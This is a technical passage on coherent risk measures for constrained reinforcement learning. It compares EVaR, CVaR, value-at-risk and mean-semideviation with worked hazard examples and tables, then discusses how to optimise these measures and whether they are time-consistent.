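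At α = 0.95 the limit is log 20, or about 3.0. For the single hazard, the adversary raises the probability from 4% to 97.1%. With two independent hazards, it raises each to 66.0% and keeps them independent, because exp(tC) factors across the hazards. Both hazards then occur in 43.6% of episodes, and the mean cost is 132.0. CVaR's envelope caps the probability of both hazards occurring at 3.2%, but EVaR limits only the average logarithm of the multipliers, so the adversary can make that outcome 272 times as likely.

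The set of models also proves the ordering

VaR_α(C) ≤ CVaR_α(C) ≤ EVaR_α(C) ≤ worst case.

CVaR is at least value-at-risk because it averages the quantiles above level α. EVaR is at least CVaR because every model in CVaR's envelope is also in EVaR's. If no outcome is more than 1/(1−α) times as likely under Q as under P, then log(Q/P) is at most log(1/(1−α)) in every outcome, and so is its average under Q, which is KL(Q, P). EVaR is at most the worst case because no model can give a mean above the worst case. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (2025) concludes that a solution that meets an EVaR cap also meets the same cap on CVaR, though the EVaR cap may be stricter than necessary.

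The table compares the measures at α = 0.95. The fourth row is for a number of near misses that follows a Poisson distribution. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (2024) derives explicit formulas for several distributions, including the Poisson. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti note in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* that the EVaR of a normal distribution is its mean plus √(2 log(1/(1−α))) standard deviations.

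| Cost | VaR | CVaR | EVaR | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 0 | 80 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Two independent hazards | 100 | 103.2 | 132.0 | 200 |
| Two hazards that always coincide | 0 | 160 | 194.2 | 200 |
| Near misses, one per episode on average | 3 | 3.47 | 4.32 | no limit |
| Normal cost, in standard deviations above the mean | 1.64 | 2.06 | 2.45 | no limit |

### The spectra behind EVaR

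Because EVaR is coherent and law-invariant, it must be the largest value of a set of spectral measures. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler show that the set contains every spectrum σ with

∫ σ(u) log σ(u) du ≤ log(1/(1−α)), with u from 0 to 1.

For one hazard, the worst spectrum is 0.03 below level 0.96 and 24.3 above it. For two independent hazards, it is 0.125 up to level 0.9216, 5.8 from there to 0.9984, and 272 above that, so no single spectrum is worst for both costs.

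These spectra are positive everywhere, while the spectrum of CVaR is zero below α. Suppose α is 0.95 and an episode costs 100 with probability 4%, 50 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. If the cost of the other 95% of episodes rises from 0 to 40, CVaR stays at 90 while EVaR increases from 97.2 to 98.3. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti prove that EVaR must increase in such cases when the highest cost has probability below 1−α, and they count this as an advantage over CVaR. The increase is small here, though, so a designer who cares about ordinary episodes would do better to give the mean some weight as well.

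### Small errors at every step

*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) points out that choosing α means choosing how far, in relative entropy, the real world may be from the simulator. Over a long episode, this distance grows much more slowly than the largest multiplier, which is what matters for CVaR.

Suppose a robot's wheels slip independently with probability 50% at each of 100 steps in the simulator. If the true probability is q > 50%, an episode in which they slip at every step is (2q)¹⁰⁰ times as likely as in the simulator. This factor stays within 20 only if q is at most 51.5%, so a cap on CVaR guarantees that the mean cost stays within budget only up to that slip probability. Each step adds q log(2q) + (1−q) log(2(1−q)) to the relative entropy, and the total stays within log 20 for q up to 62%. A cap on EVaR therefore keeps the mean cost within budget for any slip probability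 between 50% and 62%.

Like CVaR, EVaR does not account for events that have probability zero in the simulator. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) replaces relative entropy with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move between states and how far. The adversary can then put probability on a state that never occurs in the simulator but lies close to one that does.

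### What the strictness costs

With a budget of 25, CVaR at 0.95 allows a hazard with damage 100 in one episode in 80, while EVaR at the same level allows it in one episode in 1.5 million. The table shows how rare a hazard must be for other amounts of damage.

| Damage | CVaR ≤ 25 | EVaR ≤ 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 200 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 520 billion |

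When the damage is 100, the adversary must make the hazard more than 25% likely to raise the mean above the cap of 25. Under CVaR, this requires a starting probability above 1.25%. Under EVaR, the starting probability can be much smaller, because relative entropy depends on the logarithm of the multiplier, weighted by the 25% probability of the episodes where it applies.

Lowering α doesn't fix this. At α = 0.875, EVaR for the original 4% hazard is about 80, the same as CVaR at 0.95, but capping EVaR at 25 still allows the hazard in only one episode in 39,000.

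Such probabilities are too small to verify by ordinary testing. Showing that a hazard occurs in less than one episode in 1.5 million would take about 4.5 million accident-free episodes, at the same confidence level that required 59 episodes for the chance constraint. The estimate would instead come from the simulator's model of rare events, which is usually its least reliable part. An EVaR cap with a tight budget therefore comes close to banning any hazard whose damage exceeds the budget, and CVaR is the better choice for a designer who wants to trade off probability against damage.

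Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler use costs of this kind to show that no multiple of an ordinary moment bounds EVaR. If the cost C is n with probability 1/n² and zero otherwise, the mean of C² is always 1. With n = 1,000 and at level 0.95, CVaR is 0.02 and EVaR is 258. As n grows, CVaR goes to zero and EVaR goes to infinity.

At every level above 0, EVaR is finite only if E[exp(tC)] is finite for some t > 0. This holds for normal and exponential costs but fails for log-normal costs and for every power-law tail. CVaR needs only a finite mean, so for a power-law cost with tail index 3, CVaR is finite but EVaR is infinite. If an episode has a fixed length and a maximum cost per step, its total cost is bounded and EVaR is finite, but its value may depend mostly on the maximum the designer chose.

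*Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) reviews a family of measures, introduced by Pichler and Schlotter, that need fewer moments than EVaR. They replace relative entropy with Rényi entropy, and each needs only a finite moment of some order p. Order 1 gives CVaR, and the measures approach EVaR as p grows. At order 2 and α = 0.95, the adversary may choose any multipliers whose mean square under the simulator is at most 20. The single hazard then scores 89.4, between its CVaR and EVaR.

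That figure is the mean plus 4.36 standard deviations, the Cantelli bound that Tangri and Calliess used. The two agree unless the adversary would do better with negative multipliers, which it is not allowed to choose. For the policy that does damage of 100 in 80% of episodes, the Cantelli bound is 254, while the order-2 measure gives 100, the worst case. The order-2 measure therefore restores monotonicity, which the Cantelli bound violates, but it requires one more minimisation.

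### Minimising EVaR over an episode

Apart from the boundary case, the cap EVaR_α(C) ≤ d holds exactly when some t > 0 satisfies

E[exp(t(C−d))] ≤ 1−α.

The exception is when d is the highest possible cost and the policy incurs it with probability 1−α or more. For example, at α = 0.9, a policy that costs 25 in 10% of episodes and nothing otherwise has an EVaR of exactly 25, but the expectation with d = 25 is above 0.1 for every t.

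Since C is a sum of discounted step costs, the expectation is a constant times the mean of a product:

E[exp(tC)] = E[exp(tc_0) × exp(tγc_1) × exp(tγ²c_2) × …].

For a fixed t, an algorithm can minimise this by working backwards from the end of the episode. Let W_k(x) be the smallest expected product of the factors from step k onwards, starting in state x. Then

W_k(x) = min over actions a of exp(tγ^k c(x, a)) × E[W_{k+1}(x′)],

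where x′ is the next state and W equals 1 after the last step. The costs incurred before step k multiply every option by the same number, so they don't affect which action is best. The corresponding problem for CVaR, minimising E[(C−t)+], lacks this property because the excess over t depends on how much cost has already built up.

Minimising EVaR means minimising over both the policy and t, in either order, so an algorithm can solve one entropic problem for each t, add the surcharge and keep the best result. Hau and colleagues turned this into a method for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. They work with rewards, so they maximise where the formulas here minimise. They prove that if some finite or infinite β attains the best value, the policy that optimises EVaR also optimises the entropic measure for that β. An optimal policy is therefore deterministic and depends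 only on the state and the time. The result as a function of β can have several local optima, so they search a grid of β values spaced to keep the final error below a chosen tolerance. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the inverse of the tolerance.

In their experiments, the grid typically required 20 to 50 entropic problems. They tested the method at α = 0.9 on five small benchmark problems, each with 100 steps, and estimated the results from 100,000 simulated episodes. The table gives the CVaR of the return at the same level, where higher is better. The last column shows the CVaR algorithm by Chow and colleagues that tracks how much of the adversary's limit is left.

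| Problem | Minimises EVaR risk | Maximises the mean | CVaR algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | −4.62 | −4.56 | −4.83 |
| Gambler's ruin | 7.87 | 5.47 | 8.27 |
| Inventory, first version | 76.6 | 52.3 | 55.1 |
| Inventory, second version | 195 | 193 | 82 |
| River swim | 382 | 379 | 101 |

The EVaR method beat the CVaR algorithm on four of the five problems, even though the score in the table is CVaR. It took at most 6.4 seconds per problem, while the CVaR algorithm took between 15 seconds and 13 minutes. An exact CVaR method could not have lost this comparison, so the approximate CVaR algorithm must have done poorly, and Hau and colleagues mention its known flaws as a possible reason. On three problems, the policy that maximises the mean came within about 1% of the EVaR policy or did slightly better, which suggests that these problems offer little opportunity to trade reward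 for safety.

Without discounting, the factor γ^k drops out of the recursion. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément (2025) prove that in transient processes, with step rewards of either sign, a policy that does not depend on time can then optimise EVaR, as one can for the entropic measure. They argue that the undiscounted total may be the better criterion for much of risk-averse reinforcement learning.

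However, transience doesn't make E[exp(tC)] finite for every t. Suppose a robot gets stuck at the start and remains stuck at each step with probability 90%, and C increases by 1 for every further step it stays stuck. Then E[exp(tC)] is finite only for t below 0.105. EVaR at 0.95 is still finite, at 54.0, compared with a CVaR of 37.4 and a value-at-risk of 28.

Both methods assume that the transition probabilities are known. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* with a version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience. They prove that it converges to the best time-independent policy for EVaR and test it on problems small enough to store in a table.

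### EVaR as a stand-in for a chance constraint

A designer who wants a chance constraint or a CVaR cap can use EVaR as a proxy. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) measured the loss from this substitution. They prove that as β varies, only finitely many policies are optimal for the entropic measure. Their algorithm finds all of them up to a chosen accuracy, and the designer can then evaluate each one on the measure of interest.

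In a test on a shop that manages its stock over ten periods, the algorithm found 20 policies. The table shows the probability, in episodes per million, that profit ends at or below a given share of the best achievable mean profit.

| Threshold | Maximises the mean | Minimises the Chernoff bound | Best of the 20 policies | True optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the best mean | 111 | 23 | 13 | 0.6 |
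| 33% | 424 | 118 | 84 | 8 |
| 50% | 5,730 | 3,280 | 3,260 | 785 |

A very bad year was almost nine times less likely under the best entropic policy than under the policy that maximises the mean, and another 20 times less likely under the true optimum, which uses a running total of the profit. Marthe and colleagues explain that this shop earns a variable amount in every period, so how much it has already earned matters a great deal. They report that the gap to the true optimum can become insignificant in problems with sparse rewards, such as reaching a goal near a cliff. The improvement in CVaR of the profit at 0.95 was small. The best of the 20 policies scored 32.5, the one that optimised EVaR 32.3, and the one that maximised the mean 31.5.

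### Capping EVaR while maximising reward

A safety constraint poses a different problem from the ones these methods solve, since the agent maximises expected reward and has to keep the EVaR of its cost within d. For a fixed t, a penalty method would maximise

E[total reward] − λ E[exp(t(C−d))].

The first term is a sum over steps and the second is a product, so past costs affect later decisions. An agent that has already incurred a cost of s weighs the penalty for future costs exp(ts) times as heavily, while future rewards count the same as before. With t = 0.067, a cost of 10 roughly doubles that weight. The best action depends on the running total, as it does under a CVaR cap, so the simple policies that Hau et al. and Su et al. found are not optimal in general. The agent becomes more careful after high early costs, unlike one that has exceeded its budget under a chance constraint.

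EVaR also loses its step-by-step form when the designer applies it to uncertainty about the simulator instead of randomness within an episode. Benyamine and colleagues prove that in this setting, among law-invariant measures and under a monotonicity assumption, ordinary step-by-step optimisation works only for the mean, the worst case and the best case. A designer who uses EVaR there has to either give the agent extra information to track or optimise the policy directly.

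## Mean-semideviation

An EVaR cap with a tight budget comes close to banning rare hazards. Mean-semideviation is also coherent, but in its simplest form it has the opposite fault and barely responds to them. It resembles the mean-variance score, except that it penalises only the excess above the mean:

ρ(C) = E[C] + λ‖(C − E[C])+‖_p, with p ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1.

The norm ‖X‖_p is (E[|X|^p])^(1/p). For p = 1, the penalty is λ times the average excess over the mean, where outcomes below the mean count as zero. For p = 2, it is λ times the root mean square of that excess.

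Mean-variance breaks monotonicity because it penalises costs far below the mean, whereas mean-semideviation penalises only costs above it. With p = 1 and λ = 1, mean-semideviation gives the two controllers that Majumdar and Pavone compared scores of 3 and 3.125, and the lower, better score now goes to the controller that never costs more than the other.

Three of the axioms hold for any λ ≥ 0. A fixed extra cost raises the mean and leaves the excess alone, which gives translation invariance. Multiplying the cost by a positive number multiplies both terms by it, which gives positive homogeneity. Subadditivity follows from Minkowski's inequality, ‖X + Y‖_p ≤ ‖X‖_p + ‖Y‖_p. Let X = (C − E[C])+ and Y = (C′ − E[C′])+. In every outcome, the excess of C + C′ over its own mean is at most X + Y, because a shortfall in one cost can cancel an excess in the other but can't add to it. Therefore

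‖(C + C′ − E[C + C′])+‖_p ≤ ‖X + Y‖_p ≤ ‖X‖_p + ‖Y‖_p.

Multiplying by λ and adding the two means gives ρ(C + C′) ≤ ρ(C) + ρ(C′).

*Recursive Optimization of Convex Risk Measures* (2018) replaces the positive part (·)+ with a wider class of functions, so that a designer can choose a penalty that suits the problem. Some of the resulting risk measures are not positively homogeneous and therefore not coherent.

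### Why λ cannot exceed 1

The limit on λ comes from monotonicity. Suppose C ≤ C′ in every outcome, and let Δ = E[C′] − E[C]. Measuring the excess of C over E[C′] instead of E[C] lowers the excess by at most Δ in each outcome, so by Minkowski's inequality its norm falls by at most Δ. Replacing C with the larger cost C′ can't lower the norm. Going from C to C′ therefore raises the mean by Δ and lowers the penalty by at most λΔ, so the score can't fall if λ ≤ 1.

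Monotonicity fails when λ is above 1. For example, a policy might cost 100 in 99% of episodes and have its cost waived in the other 1%. The mean is 99, and the cost exceeds it by 1 in 99% of episodes, so with λ = 1.2 and p = 1 the score is 99 + 1.2 × 0.99 = 100.19. A certain cost of 100 scores 100, so the waiver makes the policy look worse. The same happens for any λ above 1 and any p if the waiver is rare enough. If the full standard deviation replaces the semideviation, a multiple as small as 0.11 is enough for this 1% waiver to raise the score.

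Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, studied an agent that maximises its expected total reward minus λ times the average shortfall below the mean, which is the p = 1 measure with the signs reversed. For λ ≤ 1, some optimal policy maximises expected future reward once the reward already collected passes a certain bound. For λ > 1, in some problems an optimal policy has to minimise future reward after a very good start, because more reward in a lucky episode would raise the mean and every poor episode would then fall further short of it.

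Baier and colleagues found that penalising the squared shortfall without taking the root can produce this behaviour for any positive λ. A corresponding fault occurs with costs. If a cost of 100 is waived with probability 10%, the mean is 90, and the cost exceeds the mean by 10 in 90% of episodes. With λ = 1 and no root, the score is 90 + 0.9 × 10² = 180, which is worse than the certain cost of 100. With the root, the score is 99.5.

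### Conflicting claims about semi-variance

Artzner and colleagues rejected a "semi-variance" measure because it is not subadditive, while Majumdar and Pavone list the standard semideviation as satisfying all four coherence axioms. Both are right because the formulas differ. The rejected measure uses the standard deviation of the truncated excess (C − E[C])+, which subtracts the average excess before squaring. The coherent measure uses the norm of the truncated excess, which squares it without subtracting the average.

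Suppose two costs are each zero with probability 1% and 100 otherwise, and are never both zero. Each cost has a mean of 99 and exceeds it by 1 in 99% of outcomes. Their total has a mean of 198 and exceeds it by 2 in 98% of outcomes.

| Penalty on the excess | Each cost | Sum for the two costs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the excess | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Norm with p = 2 | 0.995 | 1.990 | 1.980 |

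Unlike the norm, the standard deviation gives the total a larger penalty than its parts combined, which violates subadditivity. The proof above fails for the standard deviation because a smaller excess can have a larger standard deviation. When one of the costs is waived, the separate excesses add up to 1 but the total's excess is 0. The total's excess is therefore either 2 or 0, while the sum of the separate excesses is either 2 or 1 and so varies less.

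Another definition causes a similar problem. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, mention that some authors average the squared deviation over only the outcomes on the bad side of the mean. Suppose a cost is 1,000 with probability 0.1%, 10 with probability 49.9% and 0 otherwise. The square root of this average is 44.6. A second cost, which is 10 exactly when the first is 0, has a root of 5. The total of the two costs is 10 in 99.9% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest, so only the 1,000 lies above the mean, and the root is 989, far more than the sum of the two separate roots. A designer who takes a semideviation from a software library should check which formula it uses.

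### A mixture of the mean and one CVaR

For p = 1, the general Kusuoka representation takes a simple form. Pichler and Shapiro give it as

ρ(C) = sup over κ in [0, 1] of { (1 − λκ) E[C] + λκ CVaR_{1−κ}(C) },

where CVaR_{1−κ} is the average over the worst κ share of outcomes. To see why, add up C − E[C] over the worst κ share, weighted by probability. The result is κ(CVaR_{1−κ}(C) − E[C]), which can't be larger than the average excess E[(C − E[C])+]. The two are equal when κ is the probability that C exceeds its mean. Multiplying by λ and adding E[C] gives the formula.

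For the single hazard, the κ that maximizes the score is the hazard's probability, 0.04. With λ = 1 the score is 0.96 × 4 + 0.04 × 100 = 7.84. The weight on the tail equals the tail's probability, so a rarer hazard gets a smaller weight.

Mean-semideviation is not spectral because the best κ depends on the cost. In the earlier icy-day example, wear costs 10 on the 20% of days that are icy, and a crash costs 100 on a fifth of those days. The best κ is 0.2 for wear, which scores 3.6, and 0.04 for the crash, which scores 7.84. These scores add up to 11.44, but the total cost scores only 10.8, with its best κ at 0.2. The two costs are comonotone, so a spectral measure would score their total as exactly the sum of their separate scores.

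For larger p, Pichler and Shapiro's formula takes the supremum over all spectra, but for a hazard with two outcomes it again reduces to a weighted average of the mean and one CVaR. The weight on CVaR is λκ^(1/p) instead of λκ. For the single hazard and p = 2, the weight is √0.04 = 0.2, and the score is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 100 = 23.2.

The p = 1 form has uses outside control. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) uses it to bound the welfare loss of a policy chosen from limited data, and leaves other values of p open.

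### As a cap on cumulative cost

When costs are never negative, the p = 1 measure never exceeds (1 + λ) times the mean. The excess (C − E[C])+ is at most C in every outcome, so its average is at most E[C], and

E[C] ≤ ρ(C) ≤ (1 + λ) E[C].

With λ = 1, every policy with a mean cost of at most d/2 therefore meets the cap ρ(C) ≤ d, regardless of how its costs are distributed. Every policy that meets the cap has a mean cost of at most d. A policy with zero cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 1,250 in the remaining one has ρ(C) = 24.9, which meets a cap of 25, but its CVaR at 0.95 is 250.

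*Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) writes the adversary's multipliers in the risk envelope for p = 1 as 1 + λ(η − E[η]), with η between 0 and 1 in every outcome. No multiplier can exceed 1 + λ, and λ is at most 1, so the adversary can at most double the probability of an accident, compared with a factor of 20 for CVaR at 0.95. The cap also means that the measure rises little when hazards cluster. Two independent hazards of the usual kind score 15.4 together, and two that always coincide score 15.7. Under CVaR, the scores are 103.2 and 160.

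Since λ can't go above 1, the designer can make the measure stricter only by raising p. At λ = 1, the single hazard scores 7.84 for p = 1, 23.2 for p = 2 and 36.8 for p = 3, and p must be about 14 to reach the 80 that CVaR gives. The next table shows the highest probability that each cap allows for a single hazard when the budget is 25.

| Damage | CVaR at 0.95 | Mean-semideviation, p = 1 | Mean-semideviation, p = 2 |
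|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| 500 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 0.23% |
| 2,500 | 0.05% | 0.50% | 0.0098% |

With p = 2, the score of a rare hazard is roughly the damage times the square root of its probability. Doubling the damage therefore cuts the allowed probability to about a quarter, compared with half under CVaR. The p = 2 cap, like the entropic measure, gives large damages more than proportional weight, but λ and p have no units, while the entropic measure's β does.

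The p = 2 cap is more lenient than CVaR on frequent, moderate hazards. If costs are never negative, the Kusuoka form gives the largest CVaR at 0.95 that a policy can have while just meeting a budget of 25. This maximum is 500 for a cap on the mean, 256 for p = 1 and 95 for p = 2. In each case, the policy that reaches it has a single hazard with a probability of 5%. To guarantee a CVaR of at most 25 through a p = 2 cap, the designer would have to lower the budget to about 6.6.

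### Training agents with it

Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, derived a way to estimate from samples how the p = 2 measure changes with a policy's parameters. They tested it on an agent that picks one of three assets. Two have normally distributed returns, one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the other with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 6. The third has Pareto-distributed returns that are always above 1, with a mean of 3 and infinite variance.

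An agent that maximised the mean minus the lower semideviation chose the Pareto asset. An agent that maximised the mean minus the standard deviation chose the normal asset with a mean of 1, although the Pareto asset is more likely than the normal asset to exceed any given return. The Pareto asset's variance is infinite only because of very high returns, which an investor has no reason to avoid.

This advantage over the standard deviation mostly disappears for rare accidents, because nearly all of their spread lies above the mean cost. The single hazard has a standard deviation of 19.6 and a semideviation of 19.2. The semideviation still has the benefit of monotonicity.

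Luo and colleagues compared nine penalties on the spread of an agent's total reward, including the semi-standard deviation, which is the p = 2 penalty. In a maze, the short route crossed a square with a random reward and a longer route avoided it. The semi-standard deviation led agents to the longer route under all four reward distributions that Luo and colleagues tested. The plain standard deviation worked well only when the noise was close to normal. Variance and semi-variance, which omit the square root, gave unstable updates because squaring makes the gradient very sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

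In a lunar landing game with large random rewards on the right half of the ground, agents trained with the semi-standard deviation landed on the left more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 60% for those trained with the standard deviation. In both tests, the risky option added noise that averaged out to zero, so the results show that the penalty steers agents away from noise, not that it limits rare, one-sided accidents. Both papers make the measure part of the objective, so neither tests it as a safety constraint.

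Optimising the measure exactly is hard because the mean, which serves as the reference point, changes with the policy. Baier and colleagues compute the optimum for p = 1 and λ ≤ 1 with a quadratic program whose size grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If the designer instead penalises the shortfall below a fixed threshold, the computation time grows only polynomially with the number of states and the size of the rewards.

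Baier and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy may have to choose actions at random. Randomizing can help when costs are capped. For example, with p = 1 and λ = 1, a policy that costs 0 or 156 with equal probability scores 117, as does one that costs 360 in 10% of episodes and 60 in the rest. A fair coin flip between them has a mean cost of 84 and scores 115.8, so it meets a cap of 116 that both policies exceed. Under CVaR, a coin flip between two policies that exceed a cap always exceeds it too.

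Learning from samples is also difficult because one sample is not enough to estimate the excess over an unknown mean. Luo and colleagues therefore split each batch of episodes in two and estimate the mean's gradient from one half. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, change the measure instead. They draw a small batch of N outcomes, apply a risk measure to the batch as if it were the whole distribution, and define the risk as the average result over all possible batches. The new measure is coherent if the original one is coherent and law-invariant, and each batch gives an unbiased estimate of it.

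For the single hazard and batches of two, with p = 1 and λ = 1, a batch with one accident scores 75 and a batch with two scores 100. The average score is 5.92, less than the 7.84 of the original measure, because most batches contain no accident.

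## Risk judged at the start and risk judged along the way

Every measure so far turns the total cost of an episode into one number before the episode begins, and the four axioms are conditions on that number. But an agent learns its cost one step at a time, so partway through it can recalculate the risk from the cost so far and its current state. None of the axioms constrains how the new figure relates to the old one.

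The standard condition relating risk judgments made at different times is time consistency. Majumdar and Pavone state it for two streams of costs that are identical up to some step. If the first stream is judged no riskier than the second from that step on, in every state the agent could have reached by then, it must also be judged no riskier at every earlier step. They warn that a robot whose risk measure violates this condition can behave irrationally. It may deliberately incur losses, or judge a situation dangerous when it will turn out well whatever happens.

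A time-consistent agent can change its view of which of two costs is riskier when it gets new information. Time consistency requires only that if the agent would judge one cost riskier whatever it learned, it also judges that cost riskier at the start. The mean is time-consistent, for example, yet news that favours one policy can reverse the ranking of two policies by mean cost. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, suggest a test that is too strict, since it treats any such change as a sign of inconsistency. This weakens their argument that nested measures, which reapply a risk measure at every step, don't suit an agent that never stops learning. Their objection to static measures is sounder, since a risk figure for the cost up to a fixed step leaves out everything that happens afterwards.

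### A cap that fails at the start and holds one step later

Majumdar and Pavone use a two-step tree to show that CVaR is not time-consistent. The robot has only one policy, which incurs its cost at the end. The constraint is that CVaR at level 1/3, the average cost over the worst two thirds of outcomes, must be at most 0. At the start the CVaR is positive, so the policy violates the constraint. One step later the CVaR is at most 0 in both states the robot might be in, so the policy satisfies it.

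Costs with this pattern are easy to find. Take the same level and a budget of 100, and let chance decide between two states.

| State after the first step | Cost at the end | CVaR at level 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, probability 1/2 | 100 for certain | 100 |
| Risky, probability 1/2 | 200 with probability 1/3, otherwise 0 | 100 |

Seen from the start, the cost is 200 with probability 1/6, 100 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/3. The first two outcomes make up the worst two thirds, so the CVaR is (200/6 + 100/2)/(2/3) = 125. The designer rejects the policy now, even though the same test would accept it one step later in either state.

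This is like the coin flip between a steady and a risky policy, except that the randomness comes from the environment. The CVaR at the start is therefore never below the average of the CVaRs in the next states. If a cap fails in every next state, it also fails at the start, though it can also fail at the start when it holds in every next state.

A chance constraint passes this test in both directions, because the probability of exceeding the budget is the average of that probability over the next states. Weber's theorem on loss functions and thresholds, mentioned earlier with the coin flip, concerns this weaker kind of consistency. This is a small point in favour of value-at-risk and expectiles.

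Value-at-risk still fails the full condition, which compares two costs. Suppose one policy faces the two independent 4% hazards in sequence, and another faces only the first. After the first step, both policies have the same 95% value-at-risk for the total cost, 100 if the first hazard has occurred and 0 if it hasn't. At the start, it is 100 for the policy that faces both hazards and 0 for the other.

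### The tower property

Write ρ_t(C) for the risk of the total cost C as the agent assesses it at step t. At step t+1, the uncertain cost C and a sure cost of ρ_{t+1}(C) have the same risk. Time consistency then requires them to have the same risk at step t:

ρ_t(C) = ρ_t(ρ_{t+1}(C)).

This is the tower property, which the mean has. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) proves that this property is equivalent to time consistency for monotone, translation-invariant measures that assign zero risk to a cost of zero.

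The entropic measure is also time-consistent if β is the same at every step, as *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows. The quantity exp(βρ_{t+1}(C)) is the conditional mean of exp(βC), and averaging these conditional means gives the mean of exp(βC) at step t. In a discounted problem, β shrinks only because the units change. It is constant in the units of the first step, so the measure is still time-consistent.

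Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) proved in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* that the entropic family is the only one with this property. The theorem assumes that the model supplies a fresh random number, uniform between 0 and 1, at every step. It covers measures that are monotone, translation invariant, law-invariant at the start, time-consistent and relevant (they ignore no possible hazard), and that assign zero risk to a cost of zero. Every such measure is entropic for some β, where β = 0 gives the mean and β = ∞ gives the worst case. Negative values of β give risk-seeking measures, which are not convex.

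The mean and the worst case are the only positively homogeneous members of the family. A designer who wants a law-invariant, coherent and time-consistent measure therefore has to choose between these two extremes, which CVaR was supposed to avoid.

One step of the argument shows why CVaR can't qualify. Let X be a cost that the agent learns at step 1, and Y an independent cost that it learns at step 2. The tower property gives ρ_0(X + Y) = ρ_0(X + ρ_1(Y)). Nothing that happens at step 1 affects Y, so by law invariance ρ_1(Y) is the fixed number ρ_0(Y). Translation invariance then gives ρ_0(X + Y) = ρ_0(X) + ρ_0(Y), so the risks of independent costs must add up. The table applies this test to the two independent hazards at the 95% level.

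| Measure | Sum of the separate risks | Risk of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 8 |
| Entropic, β = 0.05 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Worst case | 200 | 200 |
| Value-at-risk | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR | 160 | 103.2 |
| EVaR | 194.2 | 132.0 |

Value-at-risk is not relevant in the technical sense, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it still fails the test because it doesn't add up over independent costs. A measure can pass this test without being time-consistent, as an average of two entropic measures with different β does.

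Kupper and Schachermayer derive the entropic formula from additivity by building a random walk. Each step goes up or down by a small amount ε with equal probability, plus a constant drift that makes the risk of the step exactly zero. They pick the β for which the entropic risk of the same step is also zero. By the tower property, if the walk stops at a random time, both measures give its final position a risk equal to its starting point. With a suitable stopping rule, the final position has almost the same distribution as any chosen bounded cost, so the two measures agree on that cost in the limit as ε shrinks.

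Their proof uses an infinite sequence of steps, but Beiglböck and colleagues show that two steps are enough. They also question the law invariance condition. A hazard that the agent learns about at step 1 has the same distribution as an equally likely one that it learns about at step 2, so law invariance forces the two to have the same risk at the start. Beiglböck and colleagues require equal risk only for costs that match both in distribution and in the way information about them arrives. Many more coherent measures are time-consistent under this weaker condition. Given relevance and the Fatou property, the time-consistent coherent measures are those that apply a law-invariant coherent measure at each step to the risk of what follows. By Kusuoka's theorem, each one-step measure is the largest of a set of weighted averages of CVaRs, and the weights may differ from step to step.

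Benyamine and colleagues found a similar restriction for uncertainty about the simulator. They say the designer can either give up ordinary law invariance and use nested measures, or keep a static measure and let the agent remember more.

### Compounding one-step risks

A nested measure starts from the end of the episode and works backwards. Let V_t(x) be the risk of the cost still to come in state x. Then

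V_t(x) = c(x, a) + γρ(V_{t+1}(x′)),

where a is the action the policy takes, x′ is the random next state and ρ is a one-step measure such as CVaR. Ruszczyński introduced this construction for Markov decision processes in 2010 and proved that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has this compounded form. *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018) lists the properties it assumes of the risk measure at every step: monotonicity, convexity, positive homogeneity and translation invariance.

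Three of the axioms each do a separate job in the recursion.

- Translation invariance keeps the past out of it, because past costs add the same amount to the risk of every option.
- Monotonicity lets the agent optimise one state at a time. If a change of plan lowers V_{t+1} in one next state and leaves it alone in the others, it can't raise ρ(V_{t+1}), so the best plan from step t uses the best plan in each next state.
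- Positive homogeneity lets γ move inside ρ, so that the recursion gives the compounded risk of the discounted total cost. Without it, the formula still defines a number, but a different one.

Monotonicity and translation invariance together also guarantee that standard algorithms converge. If two guesses V and W differ by at most m in every state, then V ≤ W + m, so ρ(V) ≤ ρ(W) + m, and the same holds with V and W swapped. Each backward pass therefore multiplies the largest difference between the guesses by at most γ.

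None of this depends on subadditivity, and a designer could compound value-at-risk in the same way. But for the two hazards in sequence, nested value-at-risk at 0.95 is 0, because neither step on its own reaches the 5% threshold. Time consistency is therefore not a reason to prefer CVaR to value-at-risk, and it does not prevent small risks from accumulating undetected under value-at-risk.

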